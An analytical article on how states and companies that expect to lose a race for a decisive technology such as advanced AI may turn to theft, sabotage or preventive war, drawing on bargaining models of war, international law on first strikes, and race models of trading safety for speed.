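# How Parties Behave When They Expect to Lose a Race for a Decisive Technology

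## The race, the decisive advantage and the ways to break the rules

In a technology race, two or more parties try to be the first to build the same thing. In most races the runner-up loses money or prestige and carries on. In a few, the stakes are higher, or the parties believe they are, because the winner may gain an advantage that the others can never overcome. Governments saw the atomic bomb partly this way, and many people in politics and industry now see advanced artificial intelligence (AI) the same way. Two milestones recur in the AI debate: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all of them.

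In an ordinary race, the loser follows the rules partly because it has a future to protect. A company that steals a rival's designs risks lawsuits and lost customers, and a state that attacks its neighbour risks sanctions and retaliation. If the winner's lead would be permanent, those later penalties matter less, and a party that expects to lose may do better by breaking the rules than by keeping them.

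### What makes an advantage decisive

The usual term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). More broadly, a decisive advantage is a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over its rivals, whether they are all other states or a single neighbour. Whether a lead is decisive depends on the opposition. According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

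People often mistake a temporary lead for a decisive one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of capability levels and argue that domination may require a wide gap, such as a leader at level 30 facing rivals at level 15. They find this at least as plausible as the assumption, which advocates of racing seem to make, that reaching a certain level gives the leader power even over a rival one level below. If the gap is narrow, rivals soon reach the leader's level. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) therefore argues that a winner must also stop the others from racing, or they will obtain superintelligence too. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not gain control of the Soviet Union before its monopoly ended.

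A commercial win also falls short of a decisive advantage. In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. If its productivity rose 1,000-fold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even at 10,000-fold it would account for only a modest fraction of world output. He thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize the world's resources without serious repercussions. He made an exception for a rapid jump in capability that took everyone by surprise.

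Military superiority comes closer to a decisive advantage, but a state can have the better army and still be unable to dictate terms. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give the example of a United States that might ultimately win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do it. They set two conditions for superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. The gain must come very fast, since rivals could match or interfere with a gradual one, and it must undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

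### Who can be the losing party

The losing party is the competitor that expects its rival to reach the decisive advantage first. It can be a state, a company or a faction inside either. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people controlling a superintelligence, perhaps one company or one part of the security establishment, would hold a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, and that a coup would be far more likely to succeed. A ministry, an opposition party or a minority on a company's board could therefore see itself as losing even while its own side is beating foreign rivals.

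An expectation of losing can affect a party's behaviour even if it is wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the fear that AI could undermine an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat such a search, but Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. Conversely, officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have little reason to attack a rival's programme, however far ahead it is.

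Katzke and Futerman use a small calculation to show how much a state's decision to build superintelligence can depend on its guess about what a rival will do. Suppose the United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance that building it would end in loss of control and threaten human survival. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which would end in loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad, it builds, because 10 is less than 20. If it put the chance of China building at 5 per cent instead, it would hold back.

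Such guesses have a weak basis. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian attributes this to anxiety about losing, which leads people to seize on selective evidence, such as by mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements. This is one analyst's reading of a policy debate, but it fits the broader point that a party may feel it is losing even when measurements show it is ahead.

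### From theft to open attack

Extrajudicial means are acts outside the law or the agreed rules of the contest. The table lists them in rough order of severity, judged by the danger to whole countries, so a secret treaty breach ranks above a killing even if nobody dies from the breach.

| Act | Rule that a company breaks | Rule that a state breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of secrets | Trade-secret law, and often criminal law on hacking or economic espionage | The victim country's criminal law; no treaty contains a general ban on peacetime spying |
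| Covert sabotage | Criminal law on damage to property and computers | The ban on intervention in another state's affairs; the UN Charter's ban on force if the damage is grave enough |
| Killing | The law of murder | In peacetime, the victim's right to life and the sovereignty of the country where it happens; in war, the protection of civilians |
| Secret treaty breach | Contract law, if the companies had a binding agreement | The duty to carry out treaties in good faith |
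| Open attack | Criminal law | The UN Charter's ban on force, unless the state acts in self-defence or with Security Council authority |

The mildest ways of breaking the rules are hard to separate from lawful conduct. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. Some of what they gain that way comes from reading published research, which is legal everywhere. Some comes from distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, which usually breaks the other company's terms of use and is less clearly legal. Spies who steal a model's weights, the numbers that hold everything it has learned, commit a crime. Yet *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes advice that American policymakers prepare to reverse-engineer or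 steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

It is hard to say when sabotage becomes force. Many governments look at the effects. By that standard, code that slows a computer for a day is far from an armed attack, while code that blows up a power station is close to one. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, would operate across this whole range.

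Many treaties have an exit clause, so a party can leave lawfully instead of cheating. A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Secrecy makes a breach more useful to a losing party and more dangerous to the other members, because they keep restraining themselves until they find out.

### The law on striking first

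Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree over whether a state may act before it is attacked. Some read Article 51 literally and say it may not. Others accept a narrow right to act against an imminent attack, and usually cite the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who in 1841 required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Hardly anyone extends the right to a danger that is years away. In 2004 a UN panel concluded that a state with good evidence of such a danger should take the matter to the Security Council, which can authorise force.

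The dispute depends on the difference between preemptive and preventive attacks. An attack is preemptive if the attacker strikes first because it believes it is about to be attacked. The textbook case is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai. Historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked, but the definition depends on what the attacker believed. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when the rival is not about to attack. Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, which aimed to keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons, fits that description. Israeli officials nonetheless called it preemptive, a word governments have reason to prefer because it suggests a right that many lawyers accept.

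Writing about AI also confuses preemptive strikes with preventive ones. Katzke and Futerman call a strike on American data centres preemptive because it would have to come before the superintelligence existed, but in the legal sense it would be preventive. A training run is not an armed attack, however much a rival may fear the result, and on the majority view a state that bombed the data centre without Security Council approval would break the UN Charter.

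Great powers are also harder to punish than companies when they break a rule. A court can order a company to stop using stolen designs, freeze its accounts and send its managers to prison, and the police will enforce those orders. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, can rule only if the states have consented to its jurisdiction. The winner of a case must then turn for enforcement to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. In 1986 the court found that the United States had used force unlawfully against Nicaragua. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings, and it then vetoed a resolution that called on it to comply. A company can be almost as hard to punish if it keeps its staff and assets in a country whose government shields it from foreign courts.

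### Two games

Where no court can compel restraint, each side has to benefit from holding back. Game theorists use two simple models of this situation, in which sides A and B choose at the same time whether to hold back or race. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better.

In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these numbers for the outlook of people who favour racing to AGI:

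| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. An agreement to hold back does not help unless something outside the game punishes the side that breaks it.

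In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. Katzke and Futerman think this the better model of a race to superintelligence, with these payoffs:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A holds back if B does (10 against 2) and races if B does (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, and which one results depends on each side's confidence that the other will hold back. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is above one ninth, about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth 3 to each side instead of 10, the threshold would rise to one half. This is why Katzke and Futerman argue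 that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain a treaty, provided that both governments see a race as extremely dangerous.

The two models differ on what a side gains by racing alone. In Katzke and Futerman's table that gain is small, because even the winner risks war, loss of control and the collapse of its own democracy. A government that dismisses those risks faces a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma, then cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on their revised numbers it still never does worse than holding back. The case for restraint therefore needs further support, which they look for in deterrence and the benefits of cooperation.

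Both tables also treat the two sides as equals with only two moves each. A losing party is behind, and it can also steal or sabotage the leader's work. The leader might offer a share of the gains to prevent this, but it would later have both the power and the motive to break the deal, which scholars of war call the commitment problem.

### The AI race at the end of 2026

American companies lead, but the size of the lead depends on how it is measured. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests, and American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. ChinaTalk estimates a gap of six to seven months, or 13 to 14 if Chinese companies could not follow American work so closely. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, described a gap of up to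 nine months and wrote that export controls and a crackdown on distillation were weighing on Chinese laboratories. Test scores look much closer. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index had the American company Anthropic's top model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent in October. A few points on a test can represent months of work, so the two sets of figures conflict less than they appear to.

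There is disagreement over whether any such lead could become decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power. CNAS does not expect AGI to bring dominance automatically, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at an acceptable cost. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously but see little sign that China is racing for one yet. They fear that it may feel compelled to start if the American portrayal of AI as a race gains acceptance.

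## Bargaining models: why a party about to be overtaken may attack

War destroys things that both sides want. Two governments could therefore agree on roughly the division that a war would produce, skip the fighting and share whatever it would have destroyed. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats the failure to reach such a deal as the central puzzle about war. Historians often explain a war by showing that a government expected to gain more from it than it would lose, but this doesn't explain why the government didn't bargain instead, which would have left both it and its enemy better off than fighting.

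### Why a deal should exist

Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each a 50 per cent chance of taking the whole $100. War is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30.

The same reasoning applies when one side is much stronger. Suppose it would win nine wars out of ten. The strong side would then expect to gain $70 from war, and the weak side would expect to lose $10. The strong side will insist on at least $70, and the weak side does better to agree than to fight. A party that is merely behind therefore has no reason to attack, however unfair it finds the terms.

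This result assumes only that each side has some true probability of winning, that neither side likes risk for its own sake, and that the disputed thing can be divided. Fearon found three reasons rational governments might still fail to reach a deal: private information, indivisible stakes and commitment problems.

Private information makes a settlement harder to reach because each side knows its own strength and has reason to misrepresent it. If both states in the $100 example were certain of victory, each would value war at $80 and no split could satisfy them both. Fearon's historical case is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian mistake because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese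 army, and revealing the war plan would have ruined the plan.

Some stakes look impossible to divide, such as the Spanish throne, which was in dispute before the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon thought such cases were rare, since governments can usually add money or other concessions to a bargain. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war at all. Two claimants to a throne could draw lots, with the odds set to match each side's chance of winning a war, and both would be better off because they would avoid the fighting. They may still fight because whoever loses the draw can refuse to accept the result.

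Powell also thought that scholars relied too heavily on private information to explain war. If ignorance were the only cause, governments would become less likely to fight as they learned more about each other. But Britain made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and resolved to fight in 1939 as it became surer that it could not live with his aims.

### The commitment problem

Models of the commitment problem describe a rising side, which may later break its promises, and a declining side, which must decide whether to rely on them. A party losing the race is the declining side even if its economy and laboratories are growing, because decline here means being able to obtain less by fighting later than by fighting now.

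The rising side wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it has strong reason to offer concessions. It can hand over a great deal today and promise a generous share of the future. But once it is stronger, it will gain by demanding new terms, and nobody can force it to keep its promise. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* puts it, both states know that such a guarantee "would be worthless".

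In Fearon's model, the declining side may attack even though both sides know each other's strength and aims perfectly and neither wants a war for its own sake. It attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once the other has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

Fearon's example is Germany's fear of Russia before 1914. German leaders expected Russian military power to keep growing, and a stronger Russia could press its claims in the Balkans at the expense of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack. But once stronger, it would have faced little resistance in the Balkans and been tempted to push further, so Germany had little reason to trust such a promise. Fearon does not claim that this alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and he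 concludes that fear of the future made them more willing to risk war.

Powell worked out when the problem becomes bad enough to cause a conflict. Let *V* be the value of everything in dispute, now and in future. Let *D* be what the declining side could secure by fighting now, *R* what the rising side could secure by fighting now, and *R′* what the rising side could secure by fighting one period later. The discount factor δ is a number below one that expresses how much less a future gain counts than a present one. Bargaining breaks down when

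δ*R′* − *R* > *V* − (*R* + *D*)

The left side of the inequality measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is the surplus, the value the two parties would save by not fighting. When power shifts by more than the surplus in a single period, even the largest concessions the rising party can credibly offer will not make up for what the declining party is about to lose.

### An illustrative calculation

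The following invented numbers satisfy Powell's condition and show how it works. Two sides dispute a prize that yields 1 in every period. The discount factor is 0.9, so the prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. A war destroys 20 per cent of this value and gives the remaining 8 to the winner permanently.

The declining side would win a war today with probability 0.6, so attacking is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 to it. If it waits, its chance of winning drops to 0.05 in the next period and stays there.

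If the declining side keeps the peace today, the rising side could win a war in the next period with probability 0.95. That war would be worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 to the rising side, so it will accept no less in a settlement, which leaves the declining side at most 10 − 7.6 = 2.4. That is worth 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16 today. The rising side can also offer all of today's yield, which is 1, so peace is worth at most 3.16 to the declining side. Attacking now is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so the declining side attacks, even though the war destroys a fifth of the prize and it has a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

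A smaller shift in power leaves room for a deal. If the declining side's chance of winning falls only to 0.5, the rising side can later insist on 0.5 × 8 = 4, which leaves 6 for the declining side. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 to the declining side. If its chance of winning falls below about 0.28, no promise the rising side could be trusted to keep is good enough.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. All values are those of the declining side.

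| Assumption | Attack now | Best possible peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance falls from 0.6 to 0.05 | 4.8 | 3.16 | Attack |
| Chance falls from 0.6 to 0.5 | 4.8 | 6.4 | Deal possible |
| Chance falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the rising side dictates the later terms | 4.8 | 4.6 | Attack |
| Chance falls from 0.6 to 0.05, and war destroys 40 per cent | 3.6 | 4.87 | Deal possible |
| Chance falls from 0.35 to 0.05 | 2.8 | 3.16 | Deal possible |
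| Chance falls from 0.6 to 0.05, and the rising side can later fight without any losses | 4.8 | 1.45 | Attack |

The third row matters because the original calculation assumes that the declining side gets everything the two sides save by staying at peace. A side that has just gained the upper hand may keep those savings, and then even a modest shift in power can be enough to cause an attack. The prospect of a more destructive war makes an attack less likely, because it makes attacking less attractive now and makes the stronger side more willing to make concessions for peace later.

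The last row comes closest to a decisive advantage. In the original calculation, the declining side keeps 2.4 after the shift. Only 0.4 of that reflects its remaining chance of winning, and the other 2 comes from the losses its rival would still suffer in a war. If a technology let the rival win without serious losses, that protection would disappear, and the declining side would depend almost entirely on the rival's goodwill. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It takes two dangers from him, private information and the commitment problem, and treats the commitment problem as the greater.

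In principle, the rising side could protect itself by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains, and sometimes did. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, doubt that this would work for a technology as consequential as nuclear weapons. A transfer made before the shift changes the starting balance but doesn't prevent the shift, so the declining side would soon ask for another. The transfers needed to offset a very large shift could threaten the rising side's survival.

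### First strikes and strategic territory

Powell found that the same condition explains two other kinds of conflict, one of which is the preemptive attack. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Expecting to deal with each other again doesn't make their promises more credible, because the one who is betrayed will be dead and unable to retaliate.

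Powell treats a first-strike advantage as a power shift too, because a side that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first. If war destroys 20 per cent of the prize and the sides are evenly matched, no peaceful split is stable once each side would win more than 62.5 per cent of the wars it started. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often that large. European leaders held extreme views on the value of attacking first in July 1914, but he finds no sign that they thought this made war inevitable. He thinks such advantages more likely make other disputes more dangerous by leaving less room for a deal.

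The other kind of conflict is over things that are themselves a source of power, such as high ground on a border. Conceding one of these in itself shifts power to the other side, so the side conceding has to consider what the other will demand next. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries then went to war.

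### When nobody knows how close the rival is

In the calculation both sides know exactly when power will shift and by how much. A government watching a secret weapons programme knows neither.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts come from decisions to invest in arms rather than from economic growth. A state deciding whether to arm can consider how its rival will react. Perfect transparency prevents war because the state knows that its rival would see an ambitious programme and attack before the programme succeeded, so the state does not start one.

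Secrecy upsets this arrangement. A state that can hide its programme may hope to finish it before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. Bas and Coe describe an unstable pattern that can follow in models of this type, in which one side sometimes tries to build the weapon and the other sometimes attacks. Neither side settles on one course, because secret programmes would become common if the rival never attacked, and the rival would have no reason to attack if nobody ever built the weapon in secret.

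In Bas and Coe's own model, everyone knows that the programme exists, but nobody knows when it will succeed. After each peaceful period, a side has some chance of obtaining the new technology. A government must therefore act on the shift in power it expects, and it may attack a programme that would have failed or hold back just before a rival succeeds.

In the earlier example, suppose the rival has a single chance to succeed, in the next period. If it succeeds, the declining side's chance of winning a war falls from 0.6 to 0.05, and peace from then on is worth at most 2.4. If it fails, nothing changes and peace is worth up to 6.8. The declining side does better to wait than to attack as long as the rival's chance of success is below about 59 per cent. Waiting can therefore make sense even when the potential loss is enormous, if the rival seems unlikely to succeed.

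Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* helps to explain why an attack may come late. It models a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence. If there is no agreement to stop the programme, the state waits to attack until the rival's success seems imminent. Attacking early could mean fighting an unnecessary war, since the programme might stall on its own. The state can still attack later, provided it acts before the rival succeeds. Once the rival has the weapon, the model has no further shift in power to prevent, and the two sides settle on new terms without a war.

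The observer may wait too long and be surprised by a finished weapon, or it may misread the signs and start what Bas and Coe call a "mistaken" preventive war. Some mistaken wars would happen even with excellent intelligence. In the example, a government that attacked whenever it saw a 60 per cent chance that the programme was about to succeed would, in four cases out of ten, attack one that was about to fail. Poor intelligence adds to these errors, as it did before the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

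Uncertainty can also make governments more patient. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states have to estimate future shifts in power from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in that model, but fewer than in models where everyone can see the shift coming. The two results are compatible because uncertainty about how far a visible rival will rise weakens the case for attacking it, while uncertainty about what a secretive rival is hiding can strengthen that case.

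### The laggard and the leader

A party that is behind in a race for a decisive technology has a motive to attack before the leader finishes, but it also needs a good enough chance of winning. In the table, a side whose chance of winning fell from 0.35 to 0.05 accepted the bad peace because a war today was worth even less. In that example, it would attack only if its present chance were above about 0.4. The most desperate party may therefore be too weak to start a war, and a party that is still strong but expects to weaken is more dangerous. A party that is behind in the technology can still be strong if it has a powerful army or a nuclear arsenal that the new technology has not yet made obsolete.

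A leader can have the same motive once it possesses the technology, because its advantage will shrink when others catch up. Bas and Coe find that war during such a monopoly is more likely when the rival is likely to succeed and its success would shift power greatly and have lasting effects. Their clearest example is early nineteenth-century New Zealand, where European ships brought muskets to some Maori tribes before others. Tribes with new muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. Bas and Coe argue that they did so partly to keep their neighbours from arming as well.

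The United States did not go to war to protect its atomic monopoly, although President Truman wrote himself a note in June 1946 about dropping a bomb on Stalin. Some accounts stress that the country was unprepared for another war or had moral objections to starting one. Bas and Coe add that American leaders expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb than it did. In their model, a monopolist has less reason to attack when the threat is distant, and American leaders learned of their error only after the monopoly had ended.

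Bas and Coe show that the danger of war is highest when one side has the technology and the other does not, but only under certain conditions. Before either has it, two sides with equal prospects have little reason to fight over it, because each may gain as much as it stands to lose. The danger grows when one is much more likely to succeed, or when both expect a war as soon as either does, since peace is worth less if it is going to end anyway. On Bas and Coe's account, Egypt's fear of Israel's nuclear programme should have played a part in the Six-Day War of 1967, but they acknowledge that the historical work supporting this reading is controversial.

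A leader may consider attacking even when it could hold its position indefinitely. Powell points out that most models include the cost of fighting but leave out the cost of maintaining armies. If a state must spend heavily every year to deter a rival, a war that removed the rival might look cheaper. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying permanently ahead of the Soviet Union could push the United States into war or some form of dictatorship.

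### What the models assume

Most of these models treat a state as a single decision-maker. Powell relaxed this assumption by splitting one side into two factions, one of which holds power. The ruling faction may reject a deal that would make the country as a whole better off if winning a war would improve its own chances of staying in office. It is concerned with the shift in power at home. A government could therefore attack when its country had no good reason to, which the calculation above would not predict.

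The assumption of rationality is also doubtful. A rational leader who sees an opponent stand firm should suspect that the opponent is stronger than it looked and lower his estimate of his own chance of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader doing this in an international crisis, although leaders often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight. If governments do not correct their estimates this way, they may launch attacks that the models rule out, or fail to notice that they are being overtaken.

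Both sides must also agree on what is at stake. A leader that regards its lead as temporary will see no need for large concessions, while a rival that regards the same lead as decisive may not settle for less. The models with known payoffs exclude this kind of misunderstanding. That is a serious omission for AI, where experts disagree about whether a decisive advantage is possible.

The most important assumption in the calculation may be that the winner takes the whole prize for good, so a victory ends the problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise existing commitment models for not explaining how fighting solves the problem unless one side is wiped out. An attack that only delays a rival's programme leaves the attacker facing the same shift in power a few years later, with an angrier opponent. A government that expects this gets much less from attacking than the 4.8 in the example,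 and may prefer a poor settlement.

Limited attacks can still make sense if the attacker would lose little by them. Bas and Coe leave them out of their 2012 model for simplicity, but they expect states to use them for the same reasons as full-scale war. Such an attack would destroy less and might have to be repeated, so the choice would depend on how much the attacker would lose and how likely the attack was to succeed. Sabotage is one such attack. Theft differs because a party that copies the technology can narrow the gap without slowing its rival.

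Even when every assumption holds, the models show when war can be rational but do not predict when it will happen. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Bas and Coe's 2012 model also treats the technology's arrival as a matter of chance that neither side can hasten. In a real race, the party behind can spend more, take greater risks or copy the leader, any of which changes how soon it expects to lose.

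## Race models: what the party behind does to catch up

A party that is falling behind can try to catch up by gambling on a riskier line of research, skipping safety tests or damaging its rival's work. Economists have studied such choices since around 1980, in contests between firms and between employees. In the past decade or so, several researchers have built similar models of a race to advanced AI. Much of this work concerns lawful behaviour, but the payoffs that make a losing party reckless can also make it willing to break rules.

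### Why the party behind gambles

Suppose a race has one round of research left and only the final order counts. One party is 3 units of progress behind a leader that, for simplicity, stands still. The party behind can choose a safe project, with an average gain of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, or a risky one, with an average loss of 1 and a standard deviation of 4. The standard deviation measures how widely results scatter around the average. The table below shows the chance of finishing in front with each project, assuming results follow a bell curve. The first row is for the party behind, and the second is for a party that has the same choice but is 3 units ahead of a rival that stands still.

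| Starting position | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units behind | 0.1 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 3 units ahead | 99.9 per cent | 69 per cent |

The party behind needs a gain of more than 3, which is three standard deviations above the average for the safe project but only one above the average for the risky project. The risky project will probably leave it further behind, but that does not matter because it would have lost anyway. The leader gains nothing from a bigger lead, so more variable results can only hurt it. With these two projects, a party does better to gamble as soon as it is more than a third of a unit behind. Ice-hockey teams that are losing in the final minutes use the same logic when they replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker.

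The economist Luís Cabral studied a longer race of this kind in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (2003) and gave conditions under which the leader picks the safe technology and the laggard picks the risky one. He also showed that a laggard may choose a less promising line of research simply because it differs from the leader's. If both firms follow the same approach, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the gap between them stays the same.

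Gambling is less attractive if second place is worth something. Suppose each unit of progress is worth 1, whoever wins. The risky project then lowers the value of the trailing party's progress by 1 on average and raises its chance of victory by about 16 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than about 6. A company that can still sell the second-best product may therefore choose the safe project, while a government that expects to lose its independence if it comes second would choose the risky one.

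### Trading safety for speed

In the example, a failed gamble hurts only the gambler, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which haste can hurt everyone. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

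A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* sets how much ability counts compared with risk-taking. Cutting corners will rarely make up for a difference in ability if *μ* is 10, but nearly always will if it is 0.1.

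In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or total safety if that comes to more than 1. Adding teams makes each one less careful, because each is less likely to win and so its carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster.

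Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for a few example values:

| Teams | *μ* | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
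| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case the weakest teams take the greatest risks, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win.

### When knowing the rival's position raises the danger

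In every row of the table, the danger is lowest when no party knows anyone's capability. In most rows, it is highest when everyone's capability is public, because the leader then knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead.

Let Δ be the leader's margin in capability over the runner-up, *s* the probability that the leader's AI works safely, and *e* the level of enmity. To overtake, the runner-up would have to be less safe than the leader by slightly more than Δ, so its AI would work with a probability just below *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It prefers defeat as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level of safety. With enmity at 1 and a margin of 0.3, the leader's AI has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The runner-up never wins in this model, but the leader still takes risks to deter it from rushing.

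Armstrong and colleagues explain why disaster is generally more likely when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own. With private knowledge, a reckless winner is possible only if all the teams are weak, which becomes very unlikely as *μ* grows. With public knowledge, the top two teams only need to be close in capability. Private knowledge can be more dangerous when enmity and *μ* are both low. For two teams with both values at 0.1, the chance of disaster is 94 per cent with private knowledge and 67 per cent with public knowledge.

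Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced much of the danger of public knowledge to the extreme assumption that the slightest lead in performance guarantees victory. In their model, the chance of winning instead rises with the lead, and a race is more decisive when a small lead raises that chance more. Public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In other races, rivals that discover they are far apart become more careful, and this outweighs the corner-cutting by rivals that discover they are close.

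They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The danger grew as they made the risk depend more on the loser's precautions. Losers tend to be the weaker parties, which cut more corners, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's care.

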